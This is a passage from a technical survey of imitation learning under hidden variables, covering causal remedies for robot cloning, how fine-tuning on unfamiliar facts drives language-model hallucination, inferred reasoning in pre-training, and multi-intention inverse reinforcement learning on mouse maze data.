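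Swamy and colleagues simulated five arms for 2,000 steps, with 100 trials for each combination of error rates. With the faulty formula, a small change in either rate could decide whether the learner matched the expert. The learner succeeded over a wider range of feedback error rates when the expert was less accurate, as the calculation above predicts. In one example where it failed, the learner kept pulling the arm it had first picked at random, so it was right about one time in five. With the correct formula, the learner matched the expert at every setting except a feedback error rate of exactly 50%, where the feedback contains no information.

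### Learning from the learner's own attempts

A neural network has no separate factor for the expert's actions that an engineer could delete. One solution is on-policy training, in which the network learns from histories that it produced itself. In DAgger, which Zeng and colleagues used on the table-leg task, the learner acts and the expert supplies the action they would have taken. Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching is similar. The learner predicts the expert's action, samples an action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and training raises the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action. The learner's sampled actions in these histories give no information about the hidden variable, so the network learns to rely on the results of those actions instead.

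Ortega and colleagues explain that a fixed set of recordings cannot replace the expert in this procedure. If the learner pulls arm 2 where the recording has arm 4, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that starts with arm 2 does not help, because the correct arm was probably different in that episode. Even a data set containing every possible sequence would have this flaw.

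The learner can also practise in the environment without asking the expert anything. Some forms of inverse reinforcement learning do this by adjusting the policy until its runs resemble the expert's. Swamy and colleagues compare the approaches by how far the learner's average reward per step falls short of the expert's in very long episodes. With expert corrections, the shortfall is at most

ε_on(∞) × H,

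where ε_on(∞) is the error that remains after a long time and H limits the cost of recovering from any one mistake. For practice without corrections, the limit is simply the remaining error in matching the expert. In both cases, early mistakes don't matter in the long run if the learner eventually identifies the hidden variable. For offline cloning, the limit is the sum of the errors at every step, including the early ones. Swamy and colleagues prove that the shortfall can really be that large in some tasks.

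They tested this on two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. For HalfCheetah, the expert knew the target, while the learner could tell only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. For the four-legged Ant, the learner received the target only at step 200. Giving a cloned policy the last five steps instead of the current state lowered its average reward. With DAgger, the same history did not cause a sharp decline, and it eventually helped the learner predict the expert's actions more accurately. The results come from only four training runs per method, but they fit the theory.

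Swamy and colleagues conclude that interaction with the environment is necessary and sufficient to prevent latching. This is better read as a claim about what one can guarantee without further assumptions than as a claim about every task, because offline learning succeeded over part of the range in their own bandit simulations.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) makes such assumptions. It trains one network to infer the hidden variable from each expert recording, and separate networks to predict how the environment behaves and what the expert does. When acting, the learner alternates between updating its belief about the hidden variable and choosing an action based on that belief. Modeling the environment separately from the expert lets the learner update its belief without treating its own actions as expert choices. The method requires a model in which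 the recordings reveal the hidden variable.

### Experts who never need to look

Correcting the belief is not enough when the learner needs to do something the expert never does. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot that learns from people how to pick fruit. A person can feel whether a fruit is ripe, but the robot has only a camera. When it is unsure about a fruit, the robot should turn it to see the other side, but no demonstration shows this. They call the resulting difference an imitation gap.

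In their main example, gold is behind one door and a tiger is behind another. The reward is 10 for finding the gold and −100 for meeting the tiger. The agent can listen for the tiger, for a reward of −1. The expert knows where the tiger is and goes straight to the gold. A learner that copies the expert's average behaviour picks a door at random, so its expected return, ignoring discounting, is (10 − 100)/2 = −45. If listening always reveals the right door, a learner that listens first gets 10 − 1 = 9.

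Treating its own actions as interventions does not help this learner, because it still chooses only among actions that the expert might take. Expert corrections do not help either, because an expert who is asked what to do will name the correct door and has no reason to suggest listening. The bandit problem was easier because the learner got feedback from every pull and early mistakes did little harm.

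Vuorio and colleagues propose inferring what the expert wants from the demonstrations, then planning for a learner who knows less. Their method first applies Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, using a Boltzmann model of an expert who knows the hidden variable. The demonstrations don't reveal the penalty for listening, so the designer has to specify which states or actions are suitable for exploration and set a prior over their reward. The method then uses a simulator to find the policy with the highest expected return given the learner's uncertainty, which makes listening worthwhile because it improves later choices.

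The prior largely determines how much the learner explores. Vuorio and colleagues express the reward for listening as a fraction k of the highest reward, so the true penalty of 1 corresponds to k = −0.1. In their tests, higher values of k led to more listening and more gold until k reached 1, where listening was worth as much as the gold and the learner never opened a door. In a larger maze with image input, a middle range of k produced about as much exploration as a hand-written reward function. Without the prior, the learner chose its first door at random.

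Another of their experiments shows that ignoring a hidden variable can distort an inferred reward. An expert repeatedly collected a reward and preferred a route that avoided a penalty, but that route was often unavailable. An inference method that ignored this hidden constraint could only attribute the expert's usual route to preference, and a policy trained on the resulting reward did worse. Inferring which version of the environment the expert was in solved the problem.

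In these experiments, the designer does some of the hardest work. Vuorio and colleagues supplied the correct rule for inferring the hidden variable and told the learner where it could explore. For a fruit-picking robot, someone would have to specify that turning a fruit is safe and roughly how much time to spend turning it.

### Private knowledge and shared noise

Noise that even the expert does not see requires a different correction, which *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* provides. In its airline example, staff set profit margins with seasonal patterns in mind, and operating costs they do not know at the time then change the actual price.

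The paper's model of the recorded action is

aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + nₜ,

where uₜ is what the expert privately knows and nₜ is noise with an average of zero. The learner should imitate the expert's intended action, averaged over uₜ given the history hₜ. Call this policy π_h(hₜ). Ordinary cloning instead learns

E[aₜ | hₜ] = π_h(hₜ) + E[nₜ | hₜ].

The last term is generally not zero, because the noise also affects recent states and actions. The cloned policy therefore treats some effects of the noise as if the expert had intended them.

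The remedy uses an instrumental variable, a standard tool in economics. An instrument helps to predict the learner's input but is unrelated to the noise, and it affects the action only through that input. If noise at one step is independent of noise k steps earlier, the history up to step t − k can serve as an instrument. The correct policy then satisfies

E[aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0.

One network learns to generate the latest k steps from the older history. The policy then learns to predict the generated actions from the generated histories. This keeps the part of the recent history that is predictable from older events and removes its correlation with the current noise.

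For an episode of T steps, the paper proves that the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

T²(cεν + 2δ).

Here ε is the error in satisfying the equation above, ν measures how weak the instrument is, c describes how sensitive the noise distribution is to small shifts, and δ measures how much of the expert's private knowledge is missing from the history. More data can reduce ε but not δ. The bound is also loose for long episodes. With T = 500 and δ = 0.001, the second part of the bound alone is 500, which equals the total reward from earning 1 at every step.

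The experiments used 40 recordings of 500 steps each. In the airline task, cloning did little better than a random policy, whether or not it had access to the history. An earlier method that corrected for noise but ignored private knowledge did better, and the new method did best. The new method's advantage almost disappeared when the noise lasted 20 steps, because the seasonal pattern changed about every 30 steps and the older history contained little information about the pattern's current state. The results were similar for three simulated robots with a changing target speed.

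This method does not remove the cause of latching, because π_h still averages over private knowledge as if the expert had produced the whole history, including the learner's own actions. The resulting error should be small if the history reveals almost everything the expert knew, but otherwise δ is large and the bound guarantees little.

### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Expert to query | Environment to practise in | Assumptions about causes |
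|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from inputs chosen with a causal diagram | No | No | The diagram is correct |
| Adding practice to causally chosen inputs | No | Yes | The diagram is correct and causal influences reach back only a few steps |
| Expert corrections of the learner's attempts | Yes | Yes | Later observations reveal the hidden variable and early mistakes are recoverable |
| Practice until the learner's runs match the expert's | No | Yes | Later observations reveal the hidden variable |
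| Inferred reward with a prior on exploration | No | Yes, usually a simulator | The designer knows how to explore and roughly what it costs |
| Older history as an instrument | No | No | Noise adds to the action and lasts for a known number of steps |

Expert corrections give a strong guarantee against latching, but they are often impractical with people. An operator would have to watch the robot make mistakes and keep saying what they would have done, without controlling the arm. Letting the robot practice removes the need for these corrections, but a real robot may break things while it learns, and a simulator has to reproduce the hidden variable as well as the visible scene.

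When only recordings of humans are available, the options are a causal diagram or an instrument, and both rely on assumptions that the recordings cannot fully confirm. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* says that one generally cannot verify how long the noise lasts, although statistical tests can detect some invalid instruments. If the robot could also have the missing sensor, such as a microphone for the car, adding it before collecting the data may be easier than any of these corrections.

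## Human text as a demonstration with missing knowledge and reasoning

Training a language model to predict human text is behavioural cloning. The recorded state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training) and then usually fine-tune it on questions and instructions paired with good answers, many written by people. Both stages maximise the same sum of log-probabilities as training a robot policy by cloning. The writer's knowledge, notes, earlier drafts and purpose influenced the next word, but the text does not contain them, so they belong to the hidden variable z.

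A robot that sees only the current state can miss earlier events that influenced the demonstrator's actions. A language model can avoid this problem because it can receive all the text so far, and each step adds one token to that text. By the chain rule, a model with exactly the right probability for every next token would produce each document with the same probability as human writers do. But a model can match how people write about a subject without having the knowledge they drew on.

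### Confident answers without the knowledge

Suppose a fine-tuning data set contains questions about where little-known musicians were born. The writers look each one up, so they always answer in the form "She was born in Leeds" and never write "I don't know". The musicians come from 50 towns in equal numbers, and the model has no information about any particular musician. For a new musician, the model minimises its expected loss by giving probability 1 to the words "She was born in" and 1/50 to each town, so it never answers "I don't know" either. The probabilities reflect the uncertainty correctly, but a reader sees only one town, which is wrong 98% of the time.

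Leo Gao (2021) makes the general point in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that sampling text x from a cloned model is equivalent to guessing the hidden information h and then writing as if the guess were an observation, since P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h). The model generates too many questions if it has more information than the people it imitates and too few if it has less, like the learner that never listens for the tiger.

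Following a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI, Goldberg (2023) applies a similar argument to fine-tuning in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. If the model already associates a question with its answer, the training example teaches it to use what it has stored. Otherwise, the model may memorise that one answer, which Goldberg considers harmless, or it may learn to produce plausible answers whenever it lacks the real one. The person writing the answer can't tell which case applies, because nobody has a list of the facts the model has stored.

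A reader of Goldberg's essay objected that OpenAI's own results contradicted these arguments. In tests of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, supervised fine-tuning led to fewer made-up statements than reinforcement learning did. Another reader replied that this was true only of the largest version.

### How models answer unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what a model does when it lacks the answer. They predicted that it would give a "blind guess", the single distribution of answers that minimises the training loss over all unfamiliar examples. For supervised fine-tuning, the blind guess is the averaged policy that results from treating every unfamiliar question as the same state.

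They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B separately on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In both sets, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The correct answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first set, but were half B and half C in the second. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

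In a similar experiment with trivia questions, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know". The model then gave this reply more often on less familiar test questions. When they instead relabeled the same number of randomly chosen questions, familiarity didn't affect how often the model gave it. Training a model to reply "I don't know" to the right questions therefore requires knowing which ones it can't answer.

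### Losing facts the model already knew

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also make a model wrong about things it used to get right. Averaging alone doesn't predict this, because a model that can tell which questions it knows would get the lowest loss by answering those correctly and guessing only on the rest.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the effect in PaLM 2-S, a model from Google. They asked the original model each question with ten different sets of worked examples and classed a fact as unknown if it never produced the right answer. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on a separate set of test questions followed a nearly linear rule:

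accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model had learned to answer, as shares of the whole training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them costs about 4 percentage points. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping training early avoided most of the harm. In the most extreme case, with only unknown facts in the training data, long training reduced test accuracy from 37.5% to 25.8%. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

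Gekhman and colleagues also took a training set in which the model didn't know half the answers and replaced those answers with "I don't know". After long training, the model answered 55.6% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 21% of all questions, compared with 61% for a model trained on the original answers. Correct answers fell slightly, from 39% to 34% of all questions.

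The harm from fine-tuning on unknown facts depends on how they are distributed as well as how many there are. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies to control which facts a model had seen before. When all the fine-tuning examples about one type of fact, such as what people studied, were new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a few new facts did serious damage if the training data contained no known facts of the same type. The model also paid less attention to the person's name when answering, as it would if it were guessing, because a name doesn't help to predict an answer that the model has never associated with it. Adding a small number of known facts late in training restored the attention and reduced the errors.

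In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue that the main cause is interference between similar facts. They taught a model the countries of many invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, made from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers. Learning a million new facts lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points with realistic names and by at most 4 with identifiers. With 10,000 facts, the drops were 10.3 and 2.1 points. Names that mixed realistic and random parts caused intermediate drops, which were larger when the original model's internal representations of the names were closer to those of real cities. Their explanation is that learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two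 names similarly.

This is good evidence against the idea that every unfamiliar answer does equal harm by teaching a general habit of guessing. It doesn't show what happens with the little-known musicians, because Kaplan and colleagues counted errors only on questions the model had previously answered correctly. The model might also treat random identifiers as a separate kind of question, so a habit of guessing learned from them might not spread to other questions. The most plausible reading is that cloning explains confident guesses about unfamiliar things, while interference explains much of the damage to familiar facts.

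Kaplan and colleagues reduced interference by penalising the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a copy saved early in fine-tuning. The loss of accuracy on known facts fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones.

### Matching written answers to the model's knowledge

Short factual questions are easier to control than the long answers developers use for fine-tuning. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) examined 3,468 English prompts and answers from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection. They split each answer into separate claims, generated five questions about each factual claim and sampled two replies per question from Qwen3-4B, the model they were going to fine-tune. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions produced an agreeing reply and no more than two produced a contradicting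 one. About a fifth of the factual claims failed this test.

Another model removed the unknown claims from the answers, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little remained. Becker and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. Training on the rewritten answers instead of the originals raised the share of claims supported by Wikipedia from 36.0% to 56.2%. The number of unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but the number of supported claims also halved, and the model refused to write 252 of the biographies. It also refused more answerable questions in a separate test.

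A further experiment varied the share of known claims while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data fixed.

| Factual claims in training answers that the model knew | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three training sets contained 302 refusals, but the model learned to refuse often only when the other training answers contained nothing it didn't know. Kang and colleagues' experiment with random labels suggests this is because lacking an answer is no longer a reliable sign to refuse when the training data also include confident answers that the model doesn't know. The comparison of the three training sets used one model, and the training answers with more known claims were also longer, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect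 of unknown claims.

### Text without the thinking behind it

Finished text also leaves out most of the reasoning that produced it. Suppose a web page asks for the greater of two consecutive perfect squares that differ by 35, and gives the answer, 324. The author probably worked out that (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1 = 35, so n = 17 and the answer is 18². A model trained on the page has to predict 324 straight after the question.

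The answer in this example follows from the question, so no information is private. A perfect predictor would get it right, but a real model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. Leo Gao makes the same point about a person who rarely uses a calculator because they are good at mental arithmetic. A model trained to imitate this person will use the calculator just as rarely, even if it is worse at arithmetic.

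Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat the reasoning missing from a text as a hidden variable and try to infer it. They divided web pages about mathematics into short passages and had GPT-4o-mini write the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to each one. They then trained TinyLlama, a less capable model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the passages and the inferred thoughts. Half the time, the thought came before its passage, which taught the model to reason and then write. The rest of the time, it came after, which taught the model to infer thoughts from text.

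The table shows the percentage of problems solved in MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. All the models trained on 8 billion tokens, and all except the second started from the same 480 million tokens of original text.

| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of original text without repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
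| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original text with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |
| Inferred thoughts mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4% | 20.2% |

Some of the gain probably comes from imitating GPT-4o-mini rather than from explaining the text. On MATH, thoughts mixed with unrelated passages worked almost as well as thoughts paired with the right passages, but on GSM8K the pairing made a large difference.

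Ruan and colleagues reduced the dependence on a stronger model by letting TinyLlama write its own thoughts after a short initial phase with GPT-4o-mini's. For each passage, the model wrote four candidate thoughts, and the method picked one at random with probability proportional to

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X).

The numerator is large for a thought that is plausible in itself and makes the passage easy to predict. The denominator is the probability of generating that thought after seeing the passage. Dividing by it corrects for the model's tendency to propose some thoughts more often than others. They then retrained the original TinyLlama on the chosen thoughts and repeated the process. Accuracy on MATH rose for three rounds and exceeded that of models trained on the same text without thoughts, even with equal amounts of training.

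Later work extended the idea beyond mathematics. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, inserted generated reasoning into 200 million tokens of general web text. A small model then predicted new web text as well as if it had trained on 1.80 times as much original text. Paraphrases gave a factor of 1.48, or 1.64 when all the paraphrases of a page were joined into one long document, so some of the benefit comes from longer documents rather than the reasoning in them. A stronger model again wrote the additions, so the small model may also have benefited from imitating it. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports gains from added reasoning with up to 100 billion training tokens.

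These experiments measure whether inferred thoughts are useful for training, not whether the writers had those thoughts. The model that generates the thoughts is given the passage it has to explain, so it can produce a tidy derivation even if the writer made several false starts.

### Context and later training

A long text can reveal a lot about its writer. If doctors use a certain abbreviation in one message out of ten and other people use it in one out of a thousand, seeing it once multiplies the odds that the writer is a doctor by 100. Vocabulary, mistakes and stated aims all narrow down z, so a language model often has more information about its demonstrator than a robot with a single camera frame does. But knowing that the writer is a doctor doesn't reveal the test result the doctor has just read. Leo Gao argues that enough context would solve the problem in theory, but that people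 leave too much unsaid for this to work in practice. The fine-tuning experiments above don't test his argument, because they don't measure how much context would be enough. When a model continues its own text, it can also treat its earlier guesses as an informed writer's statements, which is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

A model trained on its own answers learns something different, because the score depends on whether an answer is right, not on whether a person would have written it. Kang and colleagues showed this with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. When declining to answer also scored −3, the model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions. It learned to decline them when declining scored 0, since answering then scores better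 on average only if the model has more than a 60% chance of being right.

Becker and colleagues found a similar pattern in public versions of OLMo 3, a language model with 7 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies, and 30.7% of its claims were supported. After further training on preferences between answers and then reinforcement learning, it refused to write 229, and 51.8% of its claims were supported. On a broader set of topics, the share of supported claims hardly changed. The later stages also used different data, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from training on the model's own answers.

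For long answers, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on examples to score answer quality. This network can lack the same information as the language model. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on data in which every unfamiliar answer happened to be correct. It then gave unfamiliar answers high scores whether they were right or wrong. Training a language model on those scores would reward it for making things up.

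## Inferring rewards when goals change midway

A person repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B, and picks the one that matches their current goal 95% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the log-odds of a one-step choice equal the difference in reward between the options. At any moment, the person therefore values the matching option log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 above the other. If they hold goal A for 70% of the session and goal B for the rest, the share of choices that go to A is

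0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68.

A stationary fit uses only this share, so it infers a difference of log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75, a weak preference for A that the person never held. If they spent equal time on each goal, it would infer indifference. An assistant that relied on the first fit would always offer A, which would serve the wrong goal for 30% of the session. It would also underestimate how much the person minded.

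The order of the choices can reveal the mistake. If each goal lasts for a long stretch, two consecutive choices match about 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). For a person with a constant weak preference, they match only 56.5% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²). But if the person picked a new goal at random before every choice, their record would look exactly like that of someone with a weak preference. An observer can therefore infer changing goals only if the goals persist across choices or something in the record predicts when they change.

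### Assigning each step to an intention

The usual remedy is to assume K reward functions instead of one. A hidden variable zₜ, the intention, determines which reward is active at step t, and the person follows the Boltzmann model for that reward. The analyst knows neither the rewards nor the intentions, but could easily estimate either one from the other. Expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm for models with hidden variables, alternates between the two:

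1. Guess K rewards and a rule for switching between them.
2. For every recorded step, calculate the probability of each intention under the current guesses.
3. Refit each reward by inverse reinforcement learning, weighting each step by the probability that it belongs to that intention. Refit the switching rule too.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The switching rule largely determines whether the analyst infers a slip or a change of goal. In the example, suppose the current guesses are correct but the switching rule ignores order. Step 2 then gives a probability of 0.285/0.32, or 89%, that a person who chose B had goal B. Now suppose instead that the person has a 2% chance of switching goals at every step, and that the choice of B comes in the middle of a long run of As. Step 2 then gives a probability of over 99% that the person still had goal A and made a slip.

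The four methods below also assume that the demonstrator never plans for a change of goal. They calculate the long-term value of an action as if the current reward will stay in force. In these models, a thirsty mouse that expects to want to go home soon would ignore how far the water is from home.

### Four models of the switch

Neuroscientists developed much of this work to study animals, and one experiment has become the standard test. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave mice seven hours of free access to a dark maze with 127 nodes. For ten water-deprived mice, one dead end contained a water port.

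The earliest of the four methods treats a change of goal as a gradual drift. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, write the reward at time t as

rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖ,ₜ uₖ(s).

Each uₖ is a "goal map" that gives every location a reward, and the weights αₖ,ₜ follow a random walk that favours small changes. For the thirsty mice, the method found a water map and a home map. The water port had the highest reward at first, but home overtook it after about six seconds.

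All the runs share the same weights, so the method needs runs in which goals change at similar times. Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select 200 similar runs. Sharing weights also makes the smooth curves hard to interpret. If every mouse switched goals abruptly, but some after three seconds and others after nine, the fitted weights would still change gradually.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, instead assume that intentions switch abruptly. In their method, HIQL, the intention follows a Markov chain, so the chance of switching depends only on the current intention. Using HIQL with two intentions, they found one that led thirsty mice to the water, which they named "thirsty", and one that led the mice back to the entrance, which they named "tired".

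HIQL predicted held-out runs better than dynamic inverse reinforcement learning did, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that goals probably change in steps. But the methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the kind of change. In their simulated test, HIQL did better even when both methods had a single fixed reward. They suggest this is probably because it calculates rewards more accurately. HIQL can also place the switch between goals at a different time in each run.

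Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* that behaviour can change gradually. They describe it as a mixture of motifs whose weights can vary smoothly. For example, a mouse grooming its side might combine a grooming motif with a turning motif. However, their analysis of maze navigation assumes that the animal switches between discrete strategies.

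*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWIRL, a method in which the probability of switching goals depends on the animal's current position as well as its current goal. A mouse can therefore be more likely to change goals when it reaches the water, which a Markov chain over goals alone cannot represent. SWIRL's rewards can also depend on recent positions, so arriving at the water port can be worth more than staying there.

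Only the version with both additions accurately recovered the true rewards in a simulated grid where the agent got water only once per visit. But remembering positions takes a lot of computation, because even two positions in a 127-node maze make 127² = 16,129 combinations.

The fourth method, PRISM, replaces this fixed window with a recurrent network. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, train the network to read a run step by step and output a weight fₜ(k) for each intention k. The probability that a step belongs to intention k is then proportional to

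fₜ(k) × π(aₜ | sₜ, rₖ),

where the second factor is the Boltzmann probability of the recorded action under reward k.

| Method | How the goal changes | What the change can depend on | Goals found in thirsty mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning | Gradual drift | Time since the run began | Water, home |
| HIQL | Jumps | The current intention | Water ("thirsty"), home ("tired") |
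| SWIRL | Jumps | The current intention and position | Water, home, exploring |
| PRISM | A weight for each intention, updated at every step | Anything the network retains from the run so far | Water, home, exploring |

### PRISM's results

Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated agent that grows frustrated. The agent heads for one corner of a five-by-five grid, and a hidden counter goes up by one each time it meets a barrier. When the count is c, the agent gives up and turns back with probability 0.15c, capped at 0.9. The probability that it is still heading for the corner after three barriers is 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.55, or about 33%. A network with memory of the run can reproduce this rising chance of giving up, which a Markov chain with a constant switching rate can't.

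PRISM predicted held-out behaviour best, with HIQL close behind. The researchers also measured how far each inferred policy's value was from the true policy's. For the intention to give up, the error was 5.60 with PRISM, 6.12 with HIQL and 6.74 with a single reward. For the original goal, the single reward had the smallest error, at 2.06 against 2.40 for PRISM, although the paper's main text states that PRISM did best on both. An averaged reward can resemble the dominant goal fairly closely, as the stationary fit in the opening example leaned towards A.

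On the mouse maze, PRISM's average held-out log-likelihood was −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. In natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of about 52% and 48% for the mouse's actual move.

The comparison probably makes PRISM look better than it is. Its network receives the current action as well as the current position before it outputs the weights, so the weights used to predict an action already depend on that action. In an extreme case, an analyst could define four intentions, one for each possible move in the maze. Given the move, the network could then pick the matching intention and reach a perfect score of zero without predicting anything. Sheng and colleagues penalised rapid switching in the maze experiment, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it. SWIRL's switching rule does not use the current action.

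They then applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm remotely. They grouped the camera images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into phases that they named approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. The boundaries were consistent across objects and settings.

These phases are useful for dividing up a recording, but they are weak evidence that the operators changed goals. Someone who reaches for a pot, grips it and carries it to the stove has the same goal throughout. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that people also have preferences about how events unfold, such as the order of courses in a meal. A diner who eats soup and then cake still likes soup. The "idle" phase might consist of pauses like the ones at the drawer handle, which PRISM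 can only explain with a reward for staying nearly still.

### How many goals to look for

In all four methods, the analyst chooses the number of goals. Zhu and colleagues consider this an advantage because it lets researchers decide how finely to distinguish goals. To help choose the number, they used the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a good fit and penalises extra parameters. In a separate experiment, in which mice chose between two water spouts, both two and three intentions were reasonable by this criterion, and they chose three because that made more biological sense.

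The held-out scores that Sheng and colleagues report for PRISM kept improving with every added intention.

| Number of intentions | Mouse maze | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

They chose three intentions for the maze partly because they judged that the gains levelled off from four onwards, and partly to allow a comparison with SWIRL. For the robot they stopped at four because further segments were too short to interpret and captured brief gripper adjustments. These are sensible reasons for choosing a readable description, but they don't show that a mouse has three goals. If the network can use extra intentions to encode the current action, adding them would keep raising the scores even if the demonstrator had only one goal.

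### A water timer that looks like a change of goal

After dispensing a drop, the maze's water port gave nothing for 90 seconds. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the mice generally left the port during this time to explore or go home, although nothing forced them to. In the reward-inference studies, the recorded state is the mouse's position and does not include the 90-second timer.

A mouse that wanted only water could therefore appear to change goals. It would run to the port, drink, wander off while the port was inactive and come back later. If the recorded state included the time since the last drop, one constant reward for drinking might explain the whole cycle. Without that time, the data show the mouse behaving differently in the same place with the same options, and a hidden-intention model has to represent the difference as a new goal.

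SWIRL's history-dependent reward deals with part of the problem. In exploring mode, it assigned a mouse already at the port a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. But in the main version, the reward depends on only one earlier position, while the timer runs for about 50 decisions, since mice in the maze make about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour. Ke and colleagues found that versions with a longer history predicted held-out runs even better, though they attribute this to the mice not knowing the whole maze. PRISM's network can retain information over much longer stretches, so one of its intentions could in principle track whether the port was likely to be active.

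The timer can't explain all of the mice's behavior. Many of their later visits to the port came too early to earn water, so they were not following the timer closely. Mice with free access to water in their home cage got none from the port, yet they explored the maze in the same way. The desire to explore is probably real, but when a thirsty mouse starts exploring may depend on the port as much as on its thirst. To help separate the two, one could add the time since the last drop to the state and then check how much the extra intentions still improve prediction.

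### Better prediction and real rewards

Even if a mouse does alternate between several ways of behaving, the inferred rewards might not be what drives it. Cao and colleagues proved that an unrestricted reward can reproduce any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so K unrestricted rewards can reproduce any K such policies. A better held-out score is evidence that several policies describe the mouse better than one, but any other set of rewards that produced those policies would get the same score.

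Letting the reward change freely at every step makes the ambiguity much worse. Cao and colleagues' formula for a fixed reward leaves one free number per state. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, show that a time-varying reward leaves one free number per state at every step. For runs of 500 steps in a 127-node maze, that is about 63,500 free numbers.

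Shehab and colleagues narrow the choice by looking for the explanation with the fewest changes of reward. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task and keeps the same reward for as long as it can explain the policy, which provably gives the smallest possible number of switches. Preferring few switches is an added assumption, and it would give the wrong answer for someone who changes their mind often. But it does guard against the common mistake of treating a change in behaviour as a change of reward. Behaviour can change over time under a constant reward, as when an operator hurries near a deadline.

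Evidence from outside the recorded behaviour is more informative. In another data set, mice wandered in an empty arena while researchers measured their dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. Ke and colleagues fitted five intentions to these recordings, and the rewards inferred for each had correlations of 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27 with average dopamine levels. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which infers a distribution of rewards instead of a set of switching goals, reports a correlation of about 0.3 on the same data. The comparison is rough because the data preparation differed slightly, but it gives no sign that adding hidden goals brought the rewards closer to dopamine levels.

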